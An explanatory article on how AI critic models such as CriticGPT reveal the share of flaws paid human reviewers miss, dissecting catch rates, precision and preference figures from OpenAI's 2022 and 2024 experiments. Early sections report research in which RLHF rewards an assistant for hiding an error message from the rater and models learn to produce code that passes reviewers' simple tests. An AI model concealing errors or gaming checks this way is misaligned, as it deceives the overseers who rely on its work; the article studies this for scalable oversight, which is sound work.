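# What AI critic models show about how many flaws human reviewers miss

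## Paid reviewers, critic models and how a miss rate is defined

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that is given a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws. A flaw is a real error that would lower a well-informed reader's rating of the answer; in a computer program, it is a bug. Researchers at OpenAI built critics to help the people the company pays to check its models' answers. In two experiments, one on summaries (2022) and one on code (2024), the critics found many flaws that paid reviewers had missed. Such a result may or may not measure how much people miss when they check a model's work alone, depending on what the researchers counted and what total they compared it with.

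### Why developers pay people to rate answers

Developers want their models to give helpful, correct and safe answers, but nobody can write those qualities down as a formula for a training program to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers to the same prompt and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would like an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. One argument for having people judge answers rather than write them is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

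The judging is paid work, and there is a lot of it. In October 2026 bianet's *Humans in the machine* described brokers such as Mercor and Surge that supply AI developers with coders, lawyers and bankers to grade model outputs. One contractor told the outlet that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers the company engages. Models now supply many of the ratings too, though Lambert notes that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

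### How a missed flaw earns a reward

The answer a rater prefers can still be wrong. Lambert points out that it is often just the better of those on offer, and that a model can learn something useful even from a pair of wrong answers. Problems arise when the rater doesn't notice what is wrong.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software for a user. The installation produces an error in two separate runs, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error message so that it never appears on the screen. A rater who sees only the screen judges that run to be better, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the error.

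The usual model of RLHF assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b))), where a and b are the true worth of the two answers and β sets how closely the rater's choices follow the difference. Lang and colleagues replace the true worth with the worth that the rater expects, given what she can observe, so a flaw she cannot see subtracts nothing. Suppose that β is 1 and that A's clarity makes it worth one point more than B, but A also contains a bug that subtracts two points. A rater who notices the bug will prefer A about 27% of the time. A rater who misses it will prefer A about 73% of the time, which pushes training towards the answer with the bug. Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

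Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. After RLHF, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely rose. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their reviewers tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The trained model produced partly wrong programs that passed the reviewers' tests. The models were small and the reviewers hurried, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems, but the mechanism carries over. Training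 does little to penalise a kind of error that raters seldom catch, and rewards it if it makes the answer look better.

### What a critic takes in and puts out

OpenAI tried to help raters by giving them critiques written by a model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) define the critic's task as taking a question and an answer and writing a critique of the answer in ordinary language. They distinguish this from a simpler task in which the model only outputs yes or no to whether the answer contains flaws. A rater who sees only a "yes" still has to find the flaw. The hope is that checking a flaw described in a critique takes less skill than finding it.

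A critique is the whole text that a reviewer or critic writes about one answer, and it usually makes several separate claims. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), each comment from the critic model, CriticGPT, is attached to a passage quoted from the answer. In one example, a function must open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The model-written code in the answer tested whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT's comment identified a real flaw that is easy to miss, which is that the test is insecure because a folder with a similar name would also pass (for example, "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters).

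In the same critique, CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require more, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the severity of its other points. A nitpick is a true but trivial complaint that should not change the rating, and a hallucinated bug is a reported problem that does not exist. Critics produce both, and the set-up sometimes encourages them. Saunders and colleagues, for example, made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect. The number of comments a critic makes therefore cannot be treated as the number of flaws.

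### Catch rate, miss rate and precision

The catch rate of a reviewer or critic is the share of the flaws present that they point out. Machine-learning papers call this recall. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. An unaided reviewer is a person who checks an answer without a critic's comments, though they may have manuals and be able to run the code. The human detection gap is the set of flaws that unaided reviewers miss, and its size is their miss rate.

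Precision is the share of a critique's claims that identify real flaws, while the catch rate is the share of the flaws present that the critique identifies. One rate can rise while the other falls. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug.

Anyone with enough expertise and patience can measure precision by judging whether each reported problem is a real flaw, a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. They can't calculate a catch rate or a miss rate from the reports alone, because the denominator for both includes flaws that nobody reported.

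Ordinary ratings cannot yield a miss rate because they reflect only what the rater noticed. An answer that draws no complaint may be sound or may contain bugs that the rater missed, and the record is the same in both cases. A second rating doesn't settle this either. In the 2024 experiment, a second contractor without a critique gave a poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first had rated "flawless", which could mean that the answers were mostly good or that both contractors overlooked the same flaws.

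Researchers get around the problem by using reference flaws, which are known in advance to be in the answer because someone planted them or had already found them. If a researcher plants one bug in each of a hundred programs and reviewers point out thirty of the planted bugs, the miss rate on those bugs is 70%. Reference flaws also help researchers judge whether a critique is right, because they can check it against a known flaw. Saunders and colleagues worried that reviewers who saw a list of a critic's suggestions might accept invalid ones, and that the results would not distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

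Using known flaws to measure a miss rate has drawbacks. Planted flaws may differ from the errors that models make by themselves, and a set of flaws that people have already found leaves out any that everyone missed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, ran into a related limit when they tested an automated code reviewer at OpenAI on issues that people had already identified. If the reviewer reported a new issue, they could not determine whether it was right without further human input.

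A miss rate can be calculated by flaw or by answer. Wen and colleagues counted answers, so their miss rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted. A reviewer who finds one of three bugs in a program has missed two thirds of the flaws but has correctly marked the program as faulty, so the two rates are not interchangeable. The miss rates discussed here are by flaw unless a study's data only allow a rate by answer.

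### A batch with 40 flaws

In an invented example, a batch of answers contains 40 flaws. An unaided reviewer finds 12 of them, and a critic working separately finds 26, including 9 that the reviewer also found.

| | Critic found | Critic missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer found** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Reviewer missed** | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| **Total** | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The reviewer's catch rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the critic's is 26/40, or 65%. The reviewer's miss rate is 28/40, or 70%. Together they found 12 + 26 − 9 = 29 flaws, subtracting the 9 that both found to avoid counting them twice. Neither found the other 11. The table lists only real flaws, so it leaves out any nitpicks or hallucinated bugs the critic also reported and can't be used to calculate the critic's precision.

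In this example the true number of flaws is known, which is not the case in studies of natural errors. A researcher who had only the two lists of findings would know of 29 flaws, of which the reviewer missed 17, and would compute a miss rate of 59%. The correct figure is 70%, and the whole difference comes from the 11 flaws that nobody found.

### Three quantities that get confused

Reports of critic experiments tend to run together three quantities, of which only one is the human detection gap.

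That one is the unaided reviewer's miss rate. It is 70% in the example, where the reviewer missed 28 of the 40 flaws, and it doesn't depend on the critic.

The critic's catch rate is 35 percentage points higher than the reviewer's (65% − 30%). This difference depends on the critic as well as the reviewer. A stronger critic that found 36 flaws would widen it to 60 points, and a weaker one that found only 12 would shrink it to zero, but the reviewer's miss rate would stay at 70%. A small difference therefore isn't evidence that people miss few flaws, because the critic may miss just as many.

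The rise in a reviewer's catch rate with the critic's help is a separate measure, and calculating it requires another trial, in which reviewers see the critic's comments as they work. The table does suggest a rough ceiling. A reviewer who kept all 12 of her own findings and accepted all 17 of the critic's others would reach 29 of 40, or 72.5%, a rise of 42.5 points. If she accepted only 8 of the 17, she would reach 50%, a rise of 20 points. She might also follow a comment to a flaw that neither had found alone, or rely on the critic and overlook one of the three that only she had caught. The rise therefore depends on how reviewers respond to the critic's comments as well as on what they miss. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers found 27% of the planted flaws alone and 45% with a critic, so the rise was 18 points while the miss rate was 73%.

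Some published figures are preference rates, which are none of the three. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, led with the finding that people who had CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This means that a second trainer, comparing two critiques, preferred the assisted person's critique that often. McAleese and colleagues themselves caution that style affects such preferences, and a preference rate cannot be converted into a share of flaws missed.

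A result from a critic experiment counts as a measurement of the human detection gap only if it passes the following checks:

- The flaws and the reviewers are typical of ordinary rating work.
- The total allows for flaws that both the reviewer and the critic missed.
- Adjudication has separated the real findings from nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.
- The reviewer's figure comes from unaided work, free of the critic's influence on the people who use it.
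- Deployed code review shows the same picture.

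## Planted flaws in summaries: the first test of reviewers with a critic

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked paid reviewers to criticise summaries, some of which came with comments from a critic model. The models in the experiment followed the design of GPT-3, and newer systems have long since overtaken them. But the figures for reviewers working without the critic are still informative, because they depend only on the reviewers, the texts and the flaws.

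### The summaries and the six conditions

Each task consisted of a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as a character's motives or a ministry's duties. The answer was a summary of that aspect, at most a paragraph long. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. For this experiment the researchers chose long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words), to see a larger effect from the critic's help.

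Reviewers saw an answer written by a model, an honest answer written by a contractor, or a deliberately misleading answer that the same contractor then wrote to the same question. Contractors were instructed to make the misleading answer clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to recognise. For example, it could contradict a hard-to-find passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The contractor also wrote a critique describing the planted flaw, usually one per answer, and this critique served as the reference flaw.

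The experiment tested three kinds of answer, each with and without the critic, for a total of six conditions. The researchers assigned six reviewers to each question, one per condition, and made sure that none had seen the text before. The results therefore compare different people reading the same passage.

The reviewers were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. They wrote as many different critiques as they could think of, marked each from minor to critical, and rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They had no time limit. The researchers told them to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as this required.

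Reviewers in the assisted conditions also saw eight comments from the critic, minus any duplicates, starting with those the model scored as most helpful. They could copy a comment into their own critique with one click and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the comments they used. The critic was the same model that wrote the AI-generated answers, and it had learned to criticise by imitating critiques from the same pool of contractors.

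### What the reviewers missed

| Measure | Kind of answer | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | Misleading | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per answer | Misleading | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | Misleading | 73% | 71% |
| Answers with at least one critique | Model | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating out of 7 | Model | 5.6 | 4.9 |

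Reviewers missed 73% of the planted flaws on their own and still missed 55% when they had eight suggestions from the critic, so the critic's help reduced the number of missed flaws by about a quarter.

The ± figures are one standard error. The 95% range for the unaided catch rate is about 17% to 37%, so reviewers working alone missed between 63% and 83% of these flaws. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, the standard error of the 18-point gain with the critic is about 7 points, and the 95% range for that gain is about 4 to 32 points. The evidence that unaided reviewers missed most of the flaws is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the critic helped them.

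One example published by Saunders and colleagues concerns the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. The writer changed one phrase in the honest answer, so that it said the ministry prevented offences by judges instead of by the police service. The unaided reviewer complained of two omissions but did not mention the judges. The assisted reviewer mentioned them, using one of the critic's comments. In another example, about the Isle of Man Treasury, neither reviewer noticed that the writer had deleted the closing sentence, which said that the division had almost 50 responsibilities in all.

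The Azerbaijan answer also contained an error that the writer hadn't planted. Both the honest and the misleading versions listed "protecting ordinary citizens" as a task of the Prosecutor's Office. An unaided reviewer of the honest version pointed out that this isn't in the passage, but neither reviewer of the misleading version mentioned it. The 73% covers only the planted flaws, and nobody counted the others.

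### Why the writers of the misleading answers judged the critiques

Reviewers might accept invalid suggestions, so any comment they copied from the critic could be wrong. A copied comment adds one to the number of critiques and probably lowers the rating, whether or not it is correct. Asking the reviewer if the comment is correct doesn't help, because she has already accepted it.

The writers of misleading answers were better placed to judge the critiques, because they knew where the flaws were. The researchers therefore asked them to check whether each reviewer's critiques covered the planted flaw and whether the other critiques were valid. With the critic's help, the number of valid critiques per answer rose by about half, while the share that were valid fell only from 73% to 71%. That share should have dropped more if reviewers had been accepting the critic's comments indiscriminately.

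The critic raised the total number of critiques while the valid share stayed about the same, so the number of invalid critiques rose too. Dividing the valid critiques per answer by their share gives about 0.85 critiques per answer without the critic, about 0.23 of them invalid, and 1.35 with it, about 0.39 of them invalid.

The writers' judgments are most reliable for the flaws they planted. On other flaws, a writer's opinion carried no more authority than any other contractor's, and contractors who ranked critiques by helpfulness agreed only about 75% of the time. The paper's count of critiques that were both valid and "novel" rose only from 0.18 ± 0.05 to 0.24 ± 0.06 per answer, a difference smaller than its standard error. The evidence that the critic uncovered real flaws therefore rests mainly on the planted ones.

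In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team also calls the planted-flaw test the cleanest evaluation in the paper, but argues that in some sense the clearest test would be whether critiques make people's ratings faster and more accurate, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. Saunders and colleagues had tried something close to this early on, asking people to compare answers and treating the pooled verdict of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people produced a significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped the design because it needed too much labour.

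### The model's own summaries

The model-written summaries had no planted flaws, so there is no known flaw to check the reviewers' criticisms against. Reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries when working alone and in 78% with the critic. So for at least 24 of every 100 summaries, reviewers found a flaw with the critic's help but would have passed the summary as perfect without it.

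The increase in complaints doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody checked whether the complaints were right. The writers judged only critiques of misleading answers. The largest increases were in critiques that the reviewers themselves marked as minor and in complaints that the summary had left something out. Major and critical critiques also became more frequent, as did complaints of inaccuracy, but by less. A one-paragraph summary of a 2,000-word passage always leaves something out, and a reader with eight suggestions will usually find an omission to object to. An unaided reviewer gave 7 out of 7 to the model's summary of a text on asynchronous programming, which lets a program switch between tasks while it waits. The assisted reviewer gave it 5, and one of her three complaints was that the summary mentioned a scheduler without saying that it is called the "event loop". Whether that is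 a flaw or a nitpick depends on how much detail the reader wanted.

The number of critiques also depended on how many comments the researchers chose to show. In an earlier trial, reviewers wrote 0.74 critiques per answer with no help, 1.06 when they saw four comments and 1.31 when they saw eight. The number of comments shown may also explain some of the fall in the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9. Ratings were noisy too. One assisted reviewer marked an error in a summary as critical and still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

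Later accounts have blurred the distinction between the two kinds of answer. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that people found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries, but the 50% increase was in the number of critiques. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the experiment for the claim that evaluators miss over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The 73% figure comes from flaws that people planted in human-written summaries, and some of those flaws were not critical. The writer of the Azerbaijan answer, for example, rated his own as minor. Saunders and colleagues report no miss rate for errors the model made on its own.

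### A critic less helpful than its users

In a separate test, contractors judged individual critiques without knowing of any planted flaw. They found the best critic's comments helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, but substantially less often than critiques written by people. The test may have been a little unfair to the critic because it used only answers that people had already criticised. It left out answers whose flaws people had missed, where a critic can add the most.

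A critic that is worse than people at finding flaws can still help them find many more. To raise the catch rate from 27% to 45%, the critic had to point out the planted flaw in about a quarter of the cases where the reviewer would have missed it. If the critic's misses are independent of the reviewer's and reviewers accept every correct comment, a critic that catches only 25% of the flaws is enough, since 27% + 0.25 × 73% is just over 45%. On the same assumptions, adding a second reviewer as good as the first would raise the catch rate to about 47%.

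The assumptions are generous, since a well-hidden flaw is hard for everyone to find and reviewers do reject good comments. But the calculation shows that a critic need not be very good to produce this result. One reader misses so many flaws in a long passage that almost any second reader will find some of them, as long as the two miss different ones. The critic's comments also leave the reviewer with less to do, since she needs to find only one sentence to confirm that the passage mentions police and not judges. Saunders and colleagues did not include a condition in which reviewers saw another person's comments while writing their critiques, so the experiment can't separate the value of a critic from the value of a second opinion. They also don't report how often the critic's eight comments included the planted flaw, and the model seems to have detected some flaws that it did not mention.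 Two years later, McAleese and colleagues directly compared a critic's catch rate with a paid reviewer's on code.

A current critic might well recover more than a quarter of the missed flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether current models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These figures can't be compared with the 45%, because errors in psychology papers are different from flaws in short summaries.

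### How hard the flaws were and how closely people read

The writers tried to make the flaws hard to detect, and the researchers picked long passages. Both choices lowered the share of flaws that reviewers caught without help, so that share is a poor guide to how often they would catch flaws of ordinary difficulty. Planted flaws also may not resemble a model's own errors.

The writers did not always hide the flaw well. In two of the ten published examples, the misleading answer was blank even though the passage covered the topic, and the unaided reviewers caught both. The ten are not a fair sample, because the researchers printed only cases where reviewers had used the critic's comments on all three kinds of answer. Still, they suggest that the 27% catch rate covers some blatant flaws and many subtle ones, and that the rate for the subtle ones alone was lower.

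*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, shows how much the size of a flaw can matter. Experts checked the system's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong scores overall, but to 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Objecting to a number is easier than explaining what is wrong with a summary. Still, the gap of 26 percentage points between small and large errors is wider than the 18 points that the critic added in 2022, so a catch rate for planted flaws means little unless we know how large the flaws were.

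Reviewers were also told to read only as much of the passage as necessary. According to OpenAI, people took only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Reading a whole passage at 250 words a minute takes six to twelve minutes, so many reviewers must have skimmed. Skimming is a reasonable way to check a claim in the summary, because the reader knows what to look for, but it is a poor way to find an omission, because the reader has to know what the passage contains to notice that something is missing.

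Saunders and colleagues say the task is not very hard for people, yet reviewers missed 73% of the planted flaws. The most likely explanation is that most of the flaws were easy to confirm by reading the right sentence, but reviewers often didn't read it. If so, the 27% they caught reflects how thoroughly paid reviewers check under these instructions, and a slower reader with the same skills might have caught far more. No condition in the experiment required reviewers to read the whole passage.

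## Inserted bugs in ChatGPT code: CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The 2022 experiment did not settle whether paid reviewers miss flaws because they skim. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a test in which skimming is a much less likely explanation. The answers were short pieces of Python, and the reviewers could run the code and typically spent most of an hour on each answer. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, the researchers also gave the critic and the reviewers the same buggy programs, so they could compare catch rates directly. The reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs than the critic did.

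### How contractors planted the bugs

The programs came from the questions and ChatGPT answers that OpenAI was already collecting for RLHF. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. They then paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into the code, a step they call tampering. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had found it in someone else's code, and this description served as the reference flaw.

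In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. The original code creates n separate empty lists. The contractor replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which looks like a tidier way of doing the same thing, but in Python it creates a single empty list and n references to it. If n is 3 and the program later adds the number 5 to the first list, the 5 appears in all three. The most obvious test, printing the function's result, doesn't reveal the bug because both versions show three empty lists. To catch it, a reviewer has to know this quirk of Python or think of changing one list and looking at the others.

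McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic kept finding the bug, the contractor tried a trickier one. The critic was ChatGPT for much of the data and an early version of CriticGPT for much of the rest. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the models and the research team to find.

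Critics could still go on to catch most of the bugs that contractors had selected in this way, because the rule required only one miss in three attempts. If a critic finds a particular bug in 80% of its attempts, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Even a bug that it finds 95% of the time has a 14% chance of qualifying. The rule removed many of the easy bugs but left plenty that a critic would usually find. Contractors did not have to check that a human reviewer would miss the bug, so if the selection favoured either side in a comparison, it favoured the human reviewers.

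A critic might also find inserted bugs by noticing traces of the editing, such as a line in a different style. To test this, the researchers trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly at this. In the tenth of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs, so obvious traces of editing can't account for most of their success.

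### Training the critic on known bugs

Training a critic with RLHF requires raters to judge critiques of code whose bugs they may miss, which is the same problem the critic is meant to solve. As in 2022, planting flaws helped avoid this, because the contractor who inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it.

After planting the bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited program, three written by models and the fourth her own description of the bug. The form did not show who had written each one. She rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, how concise it was and how good it was overall. In the illustration, one critique identifies the shared list, and another is a complaint that the function's name is not very descriptive.

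Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, presumably because they recognised them, but they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. In the evaluations, the researchers made sure that no one rated their own critiques.

The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model trained on the contractors' overall ratings. The researchers added a search step that uses the reward model to choose among candidate critiques, and CriticGPT made four comments per program on average with this step. The training data appears to have contained about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, based on dividing the token totals in the paper by the average lengths.

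Training on planted bugs seems to have mattered a great deal. Critics trained only on unmodified answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was disagreement among raters. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary poor answer was better, but they agreed considerably more when they had a description of a known bug.

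The researchers compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT as well as with people. ChatGPT was prompted to criticise the code but had no special training as a critic. Both models started from the same version of a GPT-4 model, and CriticGPT received less further training than ChatGPT. CriticGPT had been trained on thousands of bugs planted by the same group of contractors, so a win over the reviewers might have reflected familiarity with the kinds of bug these contractors tended to insert. Including ChatGPT helps in interpreting the human result because ChatGPT had no such training.

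### The reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was not in English or was broken.

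Fifty minutes gave reviewers in the 2024 experiment enough time to read every line of these programs several times and still try out the code. The tampered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and only one in twenty was longer than 660. The test programs were held out from the same collection, so they were probably about as long. In the 2022 experiment, people took about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of a passage at least five times as long as one of these programs.

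The contractors were competent, equipped and unhurried, but they were not specialists chosen for each task. McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They claim that the contractors represent the experienced people OpenAI used to train both models.

### What each side caught

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. ChatGPT had no training on inserted bugs, so such training can't be the only reason the models outperformed the reviewers.

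The size of the lead is harder to state because McAleese and colleagues show the three catch rates only as bars on a chart, without printing the values. Any exact percentage given for the reviewers is therefore an estimate from the height of a bar. The figures 64%, 76% and 85% on a neighbouring chart can cause further confusion. They are axis marks for preference rates, not results, and none of them is the share of bugs that CriticGPT caught.

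Another chart in the paper plots the catch rates of five versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT on an axis whose only marks are 70% and 80%. If the marks are evenly spaced, all five models caught between 60% and 90% of the inserted bugs.

The reviewers' rate has no such clue, but the preference results allow an estimate. When contractors compared critiques of programs with inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. They had a description of the inserted bug in front of them as they did so. Suppose that a rater always prefers a critique that mentions the bug to one that doesn't, and otherwise picks at random. The preference rate for the critic is then

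50% + (critic's catch rate − reviewers' catch rate) / 2.

A preference rate of 80% would mean that the critic's catch rate was 60 percentage points higher than the reviewers'. If the critic caught at most 90% of the bugs, the reviewers caught at most 30% and missed at least 70%.

This is a consistency check, not a measurement. Raters also cared about style and thoroughness, and if they liked the way CriticGPT wrote, the real difference in catch rates was smaller than 60 points. But raters were also told to favour accurate, concise critiques, which favoured the human critiques because they contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Still, a preference rate above 80% would be hard to reach if the reviewers had caught nearly as many bugs as the critic, so "many more" seems a fair description of the chart.

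The ratings used to calculate the catch rates are the most dependable in the paper, because contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick.

### Two different results of 63%

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. These came from programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Because a person had already found every one, they can't be used to measure how many natural bugs people miss. The paper's numerical results for these bugs show how often raters preferred one kind of critique to another.

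| CriticGPT compared with | Bugs | CriticGPT preferred | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | Inserted | More than 80% | not stated |
| Unaided reviewers | Already detected by a person | 62.8% | 58% to 67% |
| ChatGPT | Already detected by a person | 62.7% | 57% to 69% |

The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side of the estimate. The ranges in the table are roughly twice as wide, to approximate the usual 95% intervals.

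Both of the lower figures round to 63%, and OpenAI publicised both. The paper's abstract uses 63% for CriticGPT's critiques against those written by people. In its announcement, OpenAI used 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, and explained the result partly by CriticGPT's fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. That explanation doesn't apply to the comparison with people, who produced fewer of both than CriticGPT did.

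Neither figure measures the share of bugs caught. Even if raters had cared only about the known bug, a preference rate of 62.8% would imply only that the critic's catch rate was about 26 percentage points higher than the reviewers'. Reviewers could have caught 30% of the bugs and the critic 56%, or 70% and 96%.

If CriticGPT beats both people and ChatGPT by the same margin, people and ChatGPT should be about equal under the Elo model that McAleese and colleagues use to summarise preferences. The model gives each competitor a single rating, as in chess, and predicts the winner from the difference between two ratings. So on the already detected bugs, raters probably liked plain ChatGPT's critiques about as much as the reviewers' own, though the paper does not say this. On the inserted bugs, ChatGPT was clearly ahead. One reason for the difference may be that the detected bugs were easier for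 people, which narrowed the gap in catch rates. ChatGPT's many nitpicks and false alarms may then have cancelled out its remaining advantage.

### Why the reviewers missed so many

McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques to find out what had gone wrong. They give three explanations, in order of importance, which they think account for most of the shortfall.

The first explanation for the missed bugs is that reviews were short. Without a model's help, contractors made fewer comments, despite typically spending fifty minutes, and so had fewer chances to mention a particular bug. But a short review can also result from missing bugs, since a reviewer who sees only one problem will write only one comment. The explanation works better for reviewers who found a real problem, decided that they had done enough and stopped looking. If that problem was not the inserted bug, the reviewer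 scored a miss even though her comment was right.

Reviewers also missed bugs because they lacked knowledge. Many tasks depended on particular Python libraries, and it was clear to the researchers that some contractors did not know them well enough. Being able to run the code doesn't always help. One of the paper's samples of CriticGPT's work is a program from an earlier security study that encrypts a message but discards the tag that would let the recipient detect tampering. The program runs without an error, and the message can be decrypted correctly. CriticGPT commented on the missing check, which a reviewer unfamiliar with encryption would have had no particular reason to look for. Contractors seldom declined a task for lack of expertise, which fits this explanation because they may not have known what they were missing.

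Last, some of the inserted bugs were hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues rank this below the other two, which is perhaps surprising given the effort that went into making the bugs subtle.

The order of these causes affects how to interpret the miss rate. If short reviews are the main cause, telling the same people to keep looking, or paying them for each real bug they find, might help them catch many more. Sending each program to someone who knows the libraries it uses could reduce misses caused by a lack of knowledge. Bugs that are hard for everyone would still be missed after either change. However, the ranking of causes is the researchers' judgment after reading the critiques. They report no trial that varied review length or matched reviewers to tasks, so the paper can't show how much either change would reduce the miss rate.

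This result weakens the explanation that seemed most likely for the summaries, that reviewers didn't read the relevant sentence. People with fifty minutes to review a short program almost certainly read the faulty line. They either didn't recognise it as faulty or didn't check it carefully enough to find out.

### What "30 times the compute" refers to

McAleese and colleagues also trained models of different sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer of the inserted bugs, and at each size the models trained as critics missed fewer than those trained in the ordinary ChatGPT way. By extending the trend for the ordinary models, the researchers estimated that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pre-training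 compute to match CriticGPT. This estimate compares CriticGPT with other models, though it is easy to misread as a comparison with people.

The estimate therefore compares two ways of improving a model and doesn't measure reviewers. McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs and to a version of CriticGPT without the search step. On natural bugs that people had already found, that version could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had become more cautious and had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

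Part of ChatGPT's advantage on natural bugs came from its longer training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was better on natural bugs too, both at finding problems and at avoiding false ones. Training on planted bugs also helped with natural ones, but nothing suggests that it helped as much there as 30 times the compute would have.

### Later tests that include people

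By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the experiment, in which a trained critic and paid reviewers separately checked the same model-written answers, though a little-known one may exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper on how well models can check code and scientific results, still cites McAleese and colleagues for the claim that trained critics catch more bugs than unaided people. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original test because the company did not release the data, which came from the production version of ChatGPT.

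Researchers have since measured critics mostly against known answers or other models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 AI-written programs, each with a description of what it was meant to do. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a program worked 68.5% of the time, and Gemini did so 63.9% of the time. These figures measure only yes-or-no verdicts and don't show how a paid reviewer would have scored.

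GitHub has since built a larger test, ReviewBench, from 219 proposed changes to open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), the list of known issues draws partly on human reviewers' comments, but the benchmark compares AI tools with each other by how many of these issues they find. In a later report, Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), two current models working together found 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up. After CriticGPT, OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer as part of gpt-5-codex, a programming model, and judged it by its precision and catch rate.

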